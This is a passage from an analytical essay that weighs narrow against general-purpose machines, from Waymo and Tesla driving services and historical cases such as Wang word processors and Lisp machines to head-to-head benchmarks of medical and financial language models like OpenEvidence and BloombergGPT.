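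Supervised driving is also a large business. Tesla had about 1.1 million customers for it at the end of 2025, most of whom had paid a lump sum. If all of them paid the $99 monthly subscription, they would bring in about $1.3 billion a year. Waymo's half a million weekly rides, at an assumed $20 each, would bring in about $520 million a year.

Measured by paid units, Tesla's general system with a human driver is far ahead of any driverless taxi. In the earlier cost comparison, a company had to pay people to handle whatever its system couldn't, whereas Tesla's customers do that work unpaid on every trip. But they have to be awake, sober and licensed to drive, so the product can't replace a taxi for anyone who isn't.

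### Is Waymo still narrow?

Waymo's boundaries have moved a long way since it served a few suburbs of Phoenix. If each city were a separate engineering project, new ones would keep taking about as long as the old ones did. One rough measure is the time from Waymo's announcement of a city to the start of regular driverless rides for the public:

| City | Announced | Public driverless rides | Months |
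|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | March 2024 | 17 |
| Austin | August 2023 | March 2025 | 19 |
| Atlanta | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 |
| Miami | December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 |
| Dallas | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 |
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 |
| San Diego | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |

The average falls from between 14 and 15 months for the first four cities to between 9 and 10 for the last four. Waymo chooses when to announce a city, often after testing there, so the drop could partly reflect later announcements. San Diego also had to wait for California's regulator, which approved the expansion only in mid-August.

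The larger change is in how many cities Waymo can prepare at once. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026. In September it opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa together, bringing its total to 14 cities by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Most of the driving ability clearly carries over between cities. But each city still takes most of a year to prepare, and it isn't public how much of that time goes to software rather than to maps, depots and permits.

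Waymo's model has also become broader. In December 2025 the company described a foundation model, a large model that it trains on broad data and adapts to several jobs. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, which Waymo fine-tuned from Google's general-purpose model Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. Their outputs help predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Waymo uses the large model to train smaller ones that can run in the car without delay.

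Waymo is narrow mainly in what it permits its cars to do and where. Its software only drives, but some of its knowledge of the world comes from a general-purpose model, so its success isn't evidence for training on one field alone. Its paid service has expanded for six years as the permitted area has grown, which fits the view that limits are a first step.

Waymo has also cut back on where its cars drive. It stopped using freeways for more than two months before the end of July 2026. On 11 November California restricted it from freeways again, and by 17 November it had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Within days it filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. These withdrawals show that Waymo's expansion has not been steady, but they also show a practical advantage of limiting where the cars drive. Waymo could stop using one kind of road and keep selling rides on the others.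 This helps protect the company, which reports 94 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its whole record (Waymo, 2026).

### Software meant to transfer

Other developers want to sell driving software that works in many cities and in other companies' vehicles. Wayve, founded in Cambridge, England, in 2017 and now based in London, trains a single network to drive from sensor data without detailed local maps. During 2025 it tested cars in hundreds of cities in Europe, North America and Japan, with safety drivers aboard. These tests are good evidence that basic driving skills transfer between cities, but much weaker evidence about driverless service, because a safety driver can correct the rare mistakes that matter most.

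At the start of 2026, Wayve had no driverless taxi service open to the public. It planned a trial in London with Uber, and Nissan had agreed to use its software for driver assistance from the 2027 financial year.

Nuro, a Californian company, used to build small driverless vehicles that carried only goods, a much narrower product than a taxi. In 2024 it switched to licensing its software for other companies' vehicles. Uber planned to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid SUVs with Nuro's system, but *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reported in June that the service had yet to launch. It was due to start in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year and in Houston by the middle of 2027. Waabi, the truck developer, also plans to put its software in taxis for Uber.

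Nuro is therefore opening its first taxi markets one metropolitan area at a time, as Waymo and Tesla did. Wayve's agreement with Nissan could put its software on many more roads much sooner, because Nissan's customers will sit in the driver's seat.

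## Older contests between dedicated and general-purpose machines

Nobody knows yet how the contests over driverless trucks and taxis will end, but several older contests between dedicated and general-purpose machines are over, some for decades. We know which machines sold and have a fair idea why.

### Word processors

In the late 1970s, an office that wanted to edit text on a screen usually bought a machine that did little else. Wang Laboratories launched its screen-based word processor in 1976 and soon led the market. IBM followed in 1980 with the Displaywriter, which cost $7,895 with a printer.

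A year later IBM launched its personal computer. A business setup with a printer cost about $4,500, and a word-processing program such as WordPerfect added about $500. The computer could also run spreadsheets and keep accounts. By the end of the 1980s, few American offices were buying dedicated machines. Wang, which had sales of about $3 billion a year in the late 1980s, filed for bankruptcy in 1992. Its larger office computers had lost customers too, so the shift away from dedicated word processors was only part of the cause.

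The two IBM machines were very similar inside. The Displaywriter ran on Intel's 8086 processor and the personal computer on the 8088, a cheaper version of the same design. The Displaywriter was a general computer that IBM had restricted to word processing, which made it easier to learn but not much faster or cheaper. IBM later sold a version of the Displaywriter's software for the personal computer, and word processing survived as a specialised product on a general machine.

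Dedicated machines lasted an extra decade in Japan, until about 2000, because they could process the thousands of written characters that early personal computers handled poorly.

### Lisp machines

Most American AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used the programming language Lisp. Lisp programs often have to check, as they run, whether a value is a number, a list or something else, and this took extra instructions on an ordinary processor. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a computer that labeled every value and checked the label while it did the arithmetic. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. began selling such computers in the early 1980s, at prices that could exceed $70,000.

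Lisp machines competed with general workstations from companies like Sun Microsystems, which engineers, banks and universities bought for all sorts of work. Those sales paid for faster processors, and better Lisp software let ordinary processors skip many of the type checks. If general processors improve by 50 percent a year, a dedicated machine that starts out three times as fast loses its lead in less than three years. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

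By 1988 the whole industry had built only about 7,000 Lisp machines. Thompson and Spanuth's chip model, which uses costs from a later period, requires more than ten times that many to justify a specialized chip, even one with a hundredfold speed advantage over a fast-improving rival. But demand for Lisp also fell when companies lost interest in AI at the end of the 1980s, so Symbolics might have failed even if workstations had not improved.

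### XCON, an expert system that paid

Much of the demand for Lisp machines came from expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. XCON was the most successful commercial example. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began developing it in 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it from 1980 to check orders for its VAX computers.

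Digital sold these computers as long lists of parts, and a missing cable or an overloaded power supply could hold up an installation. XCON worked through each order in six stages:

1. It checked for mismatched parts and added missing ones.
2. It placed components in the main processor's cabinets.
3. It fitted the remaining modules into boxes and the boxes into expansion cabinets.
4. It assigned panels to those cabinets.
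5. It laid out the cabinets on the customer's floor.
6. It worked out the cables and their lengths.

A typical rule in Digital's configuration systems added a power supply to the order when a module needed one and no supply in the cabinet had spare capacity. Barker and O'Connor (1989) put the systems' net return at more than $40 million a year.

XCON's rules needed constant work because Digital kept changing its products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. If each of those 3,100 changes took an engineer one day at $400, an invented figure, the upkeep would have cost about $1.2 million a year. The savings easily covered that, but the cost per change probably rose as XCON grew, since a new rule could alter when older rules applied.

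Hardly any other company had a problem this valuable and well defined. Many firms built expert systems in the 1980s and let them lapse once the people who maintained them moved on. No general system could do XCON's job at the time, so its history doesn't show a general machine beating a narrow one. The usual rivals were human clerks and, later, more conventional product-configuration software, which is just as narrow. Like Sutton's examples, XCON is evidence against hand-written rules more than against narrow systems.

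### Chips that took work from general processors

The Lisp machine's failure made dedicated processors look like a bad bet, but they later took over two huge jobs from general ones.

Graphics processors were first built to draw video games. A game has to apply the same arithmetic to millions of pixels, so these chips have many simple calculating units that work at once, while a general-purpose processor has a few complex ones. Neural networks need the same kind of repeated arithmetic. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a record-breaking image-recognition network on two gaming cards in less than a week, and graphics processors have since become the standard hardware for training AI.

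Graphics chips became less narrow in 2007, when Nvidia, the leading maker, released software that let programmers use them for any suitable calculation. Sales to gamers covered much of the cost of development, and Nvidia then expanded into scientific computing and AI. This is similar to starting a company in one limited domain and removing the limits later.

Bitcoin mining, by contrast, moved towards chips with only one use. Miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when combined with a batch of transactions and run through a fixed function called SHA-256. They can find it only by guessing. The network adjusts the difficulty so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes, however much computing power the miners have.

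| Period | Typical mining hardware | Guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | General processor | A few million |
| From 2010 | Graphics card | Several hundred million |
| From 2013 | Dedicated Bitcoin machine | About 60 billion |

The first dedicated mining machines made about 50 times as many guesses as a graphics card for the same electricity. The network's rewards don't increase when miners guess faster, so each new machine reduced everyone else's share. Within months, miners with graphics cards were paying more for electricity than they earned. Buyers lost nothing by choosing a chip that could only mine, because the function miners compute hardly ever changes, demand is enormous and every correct answer is equally good.

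Buyers of dedicated Bitcoin machines took on a risk, because the machines would be nearly worthless if Bitcoin mining stopped. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, used a function that depended heavily on memory, which kept graphics cards competitive until Ethereum stopped mining in 2022. The cards' owners could then sell them to gamers.

### Fixed production lines and flexible ones

Factory owners faced the same choice long before computers. For the Model T, Ford filled its plants with machine tools that each made one cut on one part. The car's price fell from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 by the mid-1920s, and Ford made 15 million of them. When buyers wanted something newer, Ford had to replace or rebuild thousands of tools, and it shut down its main car production for about six months in 1927. Chevrolet's plants relied more on standard tools, so it could change models with much less disruption,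 and it outsold Ford that year.

Ford's dedicated tools outperformed general-purpose ones for more than a decade before losing to them. Short studies of the American car industry would have reached opposite conclusions if one had ended in 1925 and the other in 1927.

Industrial robots were supposed to combine low cost with flexibility. *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, quotes the international standard's definition of an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The same model of arm can weld a car door or stack boxes of biscuits, but first an engineer has to fit a suitable gripper or tool, build the surrounding fixtures and program the movements. This work often costs more than the arm, so most owners leave the robot doing one job for years.

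Owners of flexible machines often don't use their flexibility. In 1986, the Harvard researcher Jaikumar compared American and Japanese flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of computer-controlled machine tools that can switch between parts. The American systems made an average of 10 kinds of part each, compared with 93 for the Japanese ones. The machines were broadly similar, so the difference came mostly from how their owners managed them.

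By the end of 2025, factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. These totals don't clearly favor narrow or general machines, because customers bought general-purpose arms and then paid to adapt them to specific tasks.

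Robots outside factories are more clearly specialised. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts almost 250,000 sales to businesses in 2025, of which 117,500 were robots for transport and logistics. Consumers bought another 34 million or so, mostly for household jobs. IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) records only 536 sales of robots for care at home, a job with far less predictable surroundings. IFR collects these figures from a sample of suppliers that changes every year, so they are better for comparing kinds of robot than for measuring growth.

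### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has more than a million robots, and most of them only carry things. It bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012, according to The Robot Report. Kiva's low machines drive under a set of shelves, lift it and take it to a worker, who picks out the item. The current version, Hercules, finds its way by reading a grid of coded markers on the floor, and Amazon has a stronger model called Titan for bulky goods. Amazon has prepared the whole space for the machines, as the owner of a mine does for driverless trucks.

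This arrangement avoids the hardest part of the job, which is picking up the item. Amazon has deployed only a few thousand arms that can handle goods or packages, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Each type of arm has its own task. Robin uses eight suction cups to lift parcels from a conveyor. A machine-learning model raised its success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent, cutting failures by almost a fifth. Over slightly more than a million lifts, it prevented about 16,500 failures, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

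Vulcan has a harder task. It reaches into crowded fabric compartments on the highest and lowest shelves, pushes other items aside and pulls out the right one, using force sensors to avoid crushing anything. From January to March 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent. But it passed about 19.4 percent of requests to people without attempting them, because its software couldn't plan a way to get the item. If the 5,157 attempts were all the remaining requests, Vulcan completed about 73 percent of the requests it received.

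Each time the robot leaves an item behind, the shelves have to make another trip to a person, which adds work and traffic on the warehouse floor. A robot that picks 73 percent of items therefore saves much less than 73 percent of the labour. Amazon still finds the arms useful enough that it plans to more than double their number in 2026, and it intends to expand Vulcan's use in 2027.

Amazon has also withdrawn a robot that combined more functions. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's own news site in October 2025, presented Blue Jay, which coordinated several arms at one workstation. An update four months later said that Amazon no longer used the robot, though other projects would use its underlying technology. A single failure is not enough evidence that combining tasks is a mistake.

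General AI methods are entering the warehouse through software instead. Amazon trained a foundation model called DeepFleet to direct the traffic of its carrier robots. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts but is still a warehouse robot.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are an ambitious attempt to sell a general-purpose machine for physical work. Warehouses, factories and homes are already built for human bodies, so a humanoid robot could in principle do many jobs in them without rebuilding. *Foreword WR 2025 Service Robots* (Kraus, Graf and Bregler, 2025) contrasts such robots with the market's earlier focus on robots that did a single task "really well at a low cost". It reports massive investment in multipurpose robots but very limited sales.

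Sales have grown quickly since then, though nobody agrees on how many there have been. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* gives two market researchers' totals for 2025, and TechNode (2026) and Counterpoint Research (2026) cover the first half of 2026:

| Period | Source of the count | Humanoids sold or shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR, full-size robots for professional use | About 7,000 |
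| 2025 | Omdia, in Gasgoo | About 13,000 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint Research, in Gasgoo | About 16,000 |
| First half of 2026 | TechNode | About 19,100 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |

IFR's count is lower partly because it includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres, and many of the best-selling models are shorter. The sources disagree more about how customers use the robots. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent of shipments. Counterpoint puts entertainment, research and the production of training data at more than 60 percent, with manufacturing at 13 percent and warehousing at 5 percent. Both could be right if TechNode counts entertainment, such as a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre, as commercial use.

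Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful for judging paid physical work. It implies that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. At the 2025 rate, factories would have installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time, or 75 for every humanoid. Many of the 4,000 may also do little work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, said that many humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work and that carmakers were piloting them in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

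One of the better-documented pilots of humanoid robots took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure, the Californian company that made the robots, said in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. The humanoids moved parts from a rack to a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Although their bodies were general-purpose, they did one narrow job alongside dedicated machines. The International Federation of Robotics says that most current uses of humanoids are similarly specialised and often require a person to control the robot remotely.

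A humanoid robot that does one job all day has to compete with a fixed robot arm, which has no legs to power or balance. According to The Robot Report, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) says humanoids will have to match traditional automation on cycle time, energy use and maintenance cost. Humanoids should do best where the work changes several times a shift, but such work also demands the most from their software.

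Sales of humanoid robots may soon make the answer clearer. Forecasts for 2026 shipments range from more than 50,000 (Counterpoint) to 90,000 (Bank of America). UBTECH, a Chinese maker that sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, now expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026, up from an earlier target of 2,000 to 3,000. Repeat orders from factories would be much better evidence than total shipments, which include robots that research laboratories buy to study.

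### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is one large model that developers train on recordings from many robots doing many tasks. It is meant to replace most of the programming that makes an industrial arm narrow. Developers usually build one like this:

1. People control robots remotely, and computers record the camera images, the instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and the robot's movements.
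2. The developers combine the recordings with data from other laboratories and other kinds of robot. Many start from a model that has already learned about images and language from the internet.
3. They train the model to predict the next short sequence of movements from the current images and the instruction.
4. They fine-tune it on a few new demonstrations for each customer's task.

If this works well, a new job no longer requires weeks of engineering, so the fixed cost of each new use falls sharply. The approach reduces the running cost much less and doesn't guarantee fewer failures.

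*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared general robot models with models that learned each task from scratch. The general models trained on almost 1,700 hours of robot data, about two-thirds of it from a public collection covering many robots. The comparison covered 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real-robot trials did not know which model was in control.

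After fine-tuning, the general models were usually more successful than the single-task ones. In difficult settings, they learned new tasks with a fifth to a third of the data that single-task models needed. Their results were mixed without fine-tuning, so they still needed some specialisation.

Practice on a single job seems to help too. Physical Intelligence, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that letting its general model learn from its own attempts and from human corrections more than doubled the model's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The tasks included making espresso and folding laundry. These are large gains, but halving a failure rate of 10 percent would still leave one failure in 20, far too many for most production lines.

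### A pattern, and how well it holds

In these cases, general-purpose machines seem to win where copying software costs almost nothing and mistakes do little harm. Anyone with a computer could install a better word processor, and a crash lost an afternoon's typing at worst. Dedicated machines seem to win where there is a very large volume of one job, or where a physical failure is expensive, as when a stopped welding robot holds up an entire car factory.

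High volume, errors that do little harm and easily copied software don't by themselves determine whether a dedicated or a general-purpose machine wins. Word processing and Bitcoin mining had all three, yet general-purpose computers won in word processing and dedicated chips won in mining. The two cases differed in how much buyers gained from a machine limited to one task. The Displaywriter, a dedicated word processor, had nearly the same processor as the computer that replaced it, while a Bitcoin chip did 50 times as much work as general-purpose hardware for the same electricity.

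To beat general-purpose machines, a dedicated machine needs a large volume and a large advantage that they won't soon match. Ford's tools had both until customers wanted a different car. Lisp machines had few buyers and a modest advantage that shrank every year. Amazon's carriers have an advantage because they don't have to grasp objects, and they will keep it until robots can fetch individual items cheaply and reliably.

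Game consoles fit neither version well, since both imply that the personal computer should have replaced them decades ago. A modern PlayStation uses a processor and graphics chip very similar to a personal computer's, copying a game costs almost nothing, and a crash does no real harm. Yet Sony sold about 160 million of the PlayStation 2, and Nintendo has sold more than 150 million of its Switch. Console makers can sell the hardware cheaply because they take a share of every game's price, and their restrictions make games harder to copy illegally. Restricting the console makes money for the seller even though it adds little to what the machine can do. An AI company could do the same by selling a cheap restricted product and charging other companies to reach its users.

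Self-driving trucks fall between these cases. Driving software is as cheap to copy as word-processing software, but its mistakes can kill people. Nobody has measured how much safer a highway-only truck is, and nobody knows how long that advantage will last.

These examples are also skewed, because people remember some failed machines much better than others. Wang and Symbolics are famous because they were once successful. Hardly anyone remembers the Audrey, a kitchen computer for email and web pages that 3Com withdrew in 2001 after less than six months. People also forget failed general-purpose machines. In 2012 Rethink Robotics launched Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that workers could teach by moving its arms. It cost about $22,000 and was meant to do all kinds of simple jobs, but it was less precise than ordinary industrial robots, and the company closed in 2018. A history that left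 out Baxter would make today's humanoids look like the first serious attempt at a general-purpose robot.

A fairer test would list every machine launched for a given purpose in a given year and follow all of them, including those that sold a few hundred units. It would also avoid counting one cause several times. Wang lost to personal computers and Symbolics lost to workstations while general processors were improving very quickly, so the two defeats are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

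## Head-to-head tests of specialised and general language models

Choosing between a specialised and a general language model is much like choosing between a Wang word processor and a personal computer in 1981. Unlike office managers then, today's buyers can consult dozens of published tests in which researchers gave both kinds of model the same questions.

Some of these tests compare a model trained for one field with a general-purpose model. Others compare a specialised product with a general chatbot, and the product may itself run on a general-purpose model. A medical product could therefore beat ChatGPT even if every medically trained model were worse than the model behind ChatGPT.

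Medicine has the best evidence for both comparisons, and at first sight the results contradict each other.

### Medical models

Developers usually make a medical model by fine-tuning a general one on medical text, exam questions and cases. The cleanest way to find out whether this helps is to compare the new model with the one it started from. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, did this as part of a test of 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. Some of them work at Sophont, a medical AI company. Their main measure is a win rate, a weighted average of how often a model beats the others. On tasks with checkable answers, the pairs compared as follows:

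| Medical model | General counterpart | General win rate | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Medical training clearly helped Google's two MedGemma models. The gain for Baichuan-M2, a Chinese model, is harder to attribute to medical training because its developers also trained it to reason at length before answering, which its base model doesn't do. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its general counterpart here but better on open-ended tasks, where it scored 0.568 to the counterpart's 0.516.

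However, buyers can also choose general models other than the one a medical model was built on. The choice of starting model mattered more than the medical training. The general model Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 0.663, and even Qwen3 14B, a general reasoning model about half the size of MedGemma 27B, scored 0.544.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps in *LiveMedBench*. They collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities where verified physicians had given advice. One AI model turned each physician's advice into a checklist, with points for useful statements and penalties for harmful ones, and another marked the tested models' answers. The score is the share of available points a model earned after penalties. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2 percent, while MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 percent.

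Yan and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that general models consistently outperform medical ones. Baichuan-M3, a medical model, scored 25.6 percent, ahead of the general models Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.0 percent. Size doesn't fully explain MedGemma's low score, since Qwen3 14B scored 15.4 percent.

The cases may have been in some of the general models' training data. Yan and colleagues checked this by separately analysing cases posted after each model's training data ended, and 32 of 38 models did worse on them. But the largest drop was only about 4 percent, far too little to explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and MedGemma. The marking is a bigger worry, because the AI marker came from OpenAI, as did the two top models, and its scores correlated with physicians' scores at only 0.54 in a check of 50 cases. Marking of this quality is reliable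 enough to support a gap of 33 points, but not one of two or three.

Six models also got access to a medical library for a set of new cases. Qwen3 14B's score rose from 8.7 to 15.5 percent, while GPT-5.2 gained only a third of a percentage point. Looking things up is a large part of what specialised medical products offer, so this result suggests that these products add less accuracy as the underlying model improves.

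### OpenEvidence and the general chatbots

OpenEvidence is an American service that answers clinicians' questions with references to medical research. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) report in *OpenEvidence* that its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls it a search engine rather than an "answer engine". The company doesn't disclose its base model, so a test of OpenEvidence measures the whole product and can't show how much of the result comes from medical training and how much from search, instructions or layout.

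The largest test by physicians came out in its favour. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, started with questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. An AI model reworded them slightly to protect privacy. The test then worked like this:

1. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question. The general models could search the web.
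2. A physician in the relevant specialty saw two of the four answers side by side, in identical formatting and without the systems' names.
3. The physician said which answer was better, and by how much, on five separate qualities.

In all, 149 physicians in 36 states made 1,156 comparisons covering 620 questions. The main score is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting as neither. Two-thirds of the physicians saw the answers without their citations, and the main results come from that group:

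| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

On average, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than the general models in about 41 percent of comparisons, less accurate in about 16 percent, and tied in the rest. When only "much better" counted as a win, its accuracy lead shrank to 9.6 points. So physicians usually thought the general models' answers were about as accurate or only slightly less so, a smaller difference than the headline result suggests.

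The researchers, from institutions including the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard and Stanford, are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. As a safeguard, the researchers set their analysis plan in advance, and the statistician who carried it out didn't know which system was which. They have also published the questions, answers and ratings.

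The makeup of the sample is a more serious problem. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2 percent completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised or preferred its style. Its accuracy lead was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have increased the lead but can't explain all of it.

Some of the five ratings are also less reliable than others. Physicians in the main group judged the quality of sources without seeing the citations. They agreed with each other on ease of checking barely more often than chance would predict. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower because its answer was the shorter one in 83 percent of its comparisons. When its answer was the longer one, its accuracy score was slightly positive. OpenEvidence kept a clear lead whether its answers were longer or shorter.

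### The opposite result

In the same month, *Nature Medicine* published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026). The researchers, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, tested OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives most of the scores, and Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology news site heise, adds the physicians' ratings:

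| System | 500 exam questions (MedQA) | 500 HealthBench tasks, out of 100 | 100 real queries, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summaries | not included | not included | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench scores written answers against physicians' checklists. The real queries came from doctors at NYU Langone who had put them to the hospital's own GPT service. Three physicians from a panel of twelve rated each answer without knowing which system wrote it. Their safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but Dennstädt reports that the physicians often commented on missing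 content in OpenEvidence's answers. UpToDate's product declined to answer 19 percent of the real queries, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the general models.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the paper. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its service to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. The complaint is not absurd, since the researchers recommended that hospitals develop their own models, but a motive doesn't make the scores wrong. OpenEvidence also had an obvious interest in the survey it ran.

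The criticisms of the method matter more. Peer reviewers warned that general models had probably seen the answers to the public tests in training, and the researchers added the real queries in response. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the result. Monnerat points out in *Frontier AI Takes the Lead in Clinical Benchmarking, but Real-World Questions Persist* that the researchers used the clinical products through a web browser and didn't assess the quality of their citations, which are one of the main reasons to use such products.

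The study's strongest evidence comes from the real queries, because memorised answers can't explain the results on them. But there were only 100, all from one hospital system.

### How all four results can be true

The two tests are consistent. Warner and colleagues found that medical training improved MedGemma 27B over its base model, and Yan and colleagues found that MedGemma 27B was still far behind a stronger general model.

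The two product tests are harder to reconcile. Each favoured the kind of system whose users had supplied the real questions. Doctors may send quick questions about evidence to OpenEvidence and messier requests to a general chatbot, so each sample of questions would suit the system it came from. Feng and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with differences in raters and scoring.

This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench questions and got opposite results. On 187 of these questions, Feng and colleagues found OpenEvidence ahead by 14.1 points on accuracy and by more on the other four qualities. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence was 25 points behind GPT-5.2.

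One study scored HealthBench by asking physicians which of two answers they preferred, and the other by having a panel of AI models assess the answers. AI markers can be unreliable. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeat the physicians' task, it favoured its own answers so much that its rankings tended to be the opposite of the physicians'. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no systematic self-preference on other clinical cases, but its three leading AI markers disagreed with physicians and with one another. GPT-5 marked one set of diagnostic cases 15 points lower than the physicians did.

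But the AI markers in the OpenEvidence survey generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so replacing physicians with AI markers probably isn't enough to reverse the result. An answer scores well on a checklist by covering expected points, while a doctor choosing between two answers may prefer the one that is easier to use. The studies also tested different versions of most of the systems. No one has used both scoring methods on the same set of answers, which would test whether the scoring method explains the different results.

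In a later test, one system's rank depended heavily on the type of question. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten systems 1,536 tasks in Chinese. Two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second overall. But OpenEvidence ranked seventh on scenarios that stated the clinical question and first on real laboratory reports, where the system had to spot the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website and didn't test the general models with a medical search tool, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

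The evidence so far suggests that a well-designed product can give doctors answers they prefer for the questions they ask it. There is no good evidence that it has more medical knowledge than the best general models.

### Finance: BloombergGPT

BloombergGPT, the best-known attempt to build a specialised language model from scratch, lost its lead almost immediately. Bloomberg, the financial data company, described the model in March 2023. It has 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Bloomberg trained it on a roughly even mix of financial documents and general text. It beat open general models of similar size on most financial tasks, such as judging whether a news item was good or bad for a company.

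OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 percent right and BloombergGPT 43 percent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places. Bloomberg hadn't released its model, so the researchers had to rely on its published scores.

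The result suggests that Bloomberg's excellent private archive couldn't make up for a weaker model. It doesn't show that financial data is useless, because GPT-4 was probably a much larger and more expensive model. Bloomberg paid a high fixed cost just before general models improved sharply.

Cheaper specialisation has done better against general models. FinGPT, an open-source project, fine-tuned a small open model to classify the tone of financial news and reported that it beat GPT-4 on several standard tests. The project reported that this training cost less than $20, compared with an estimated $2.7 million for BloombergGPT. A company that needs millions of such classifications could reasonably choose the small model, although it would not be useful for other tasks, such as answering questions about a merger.

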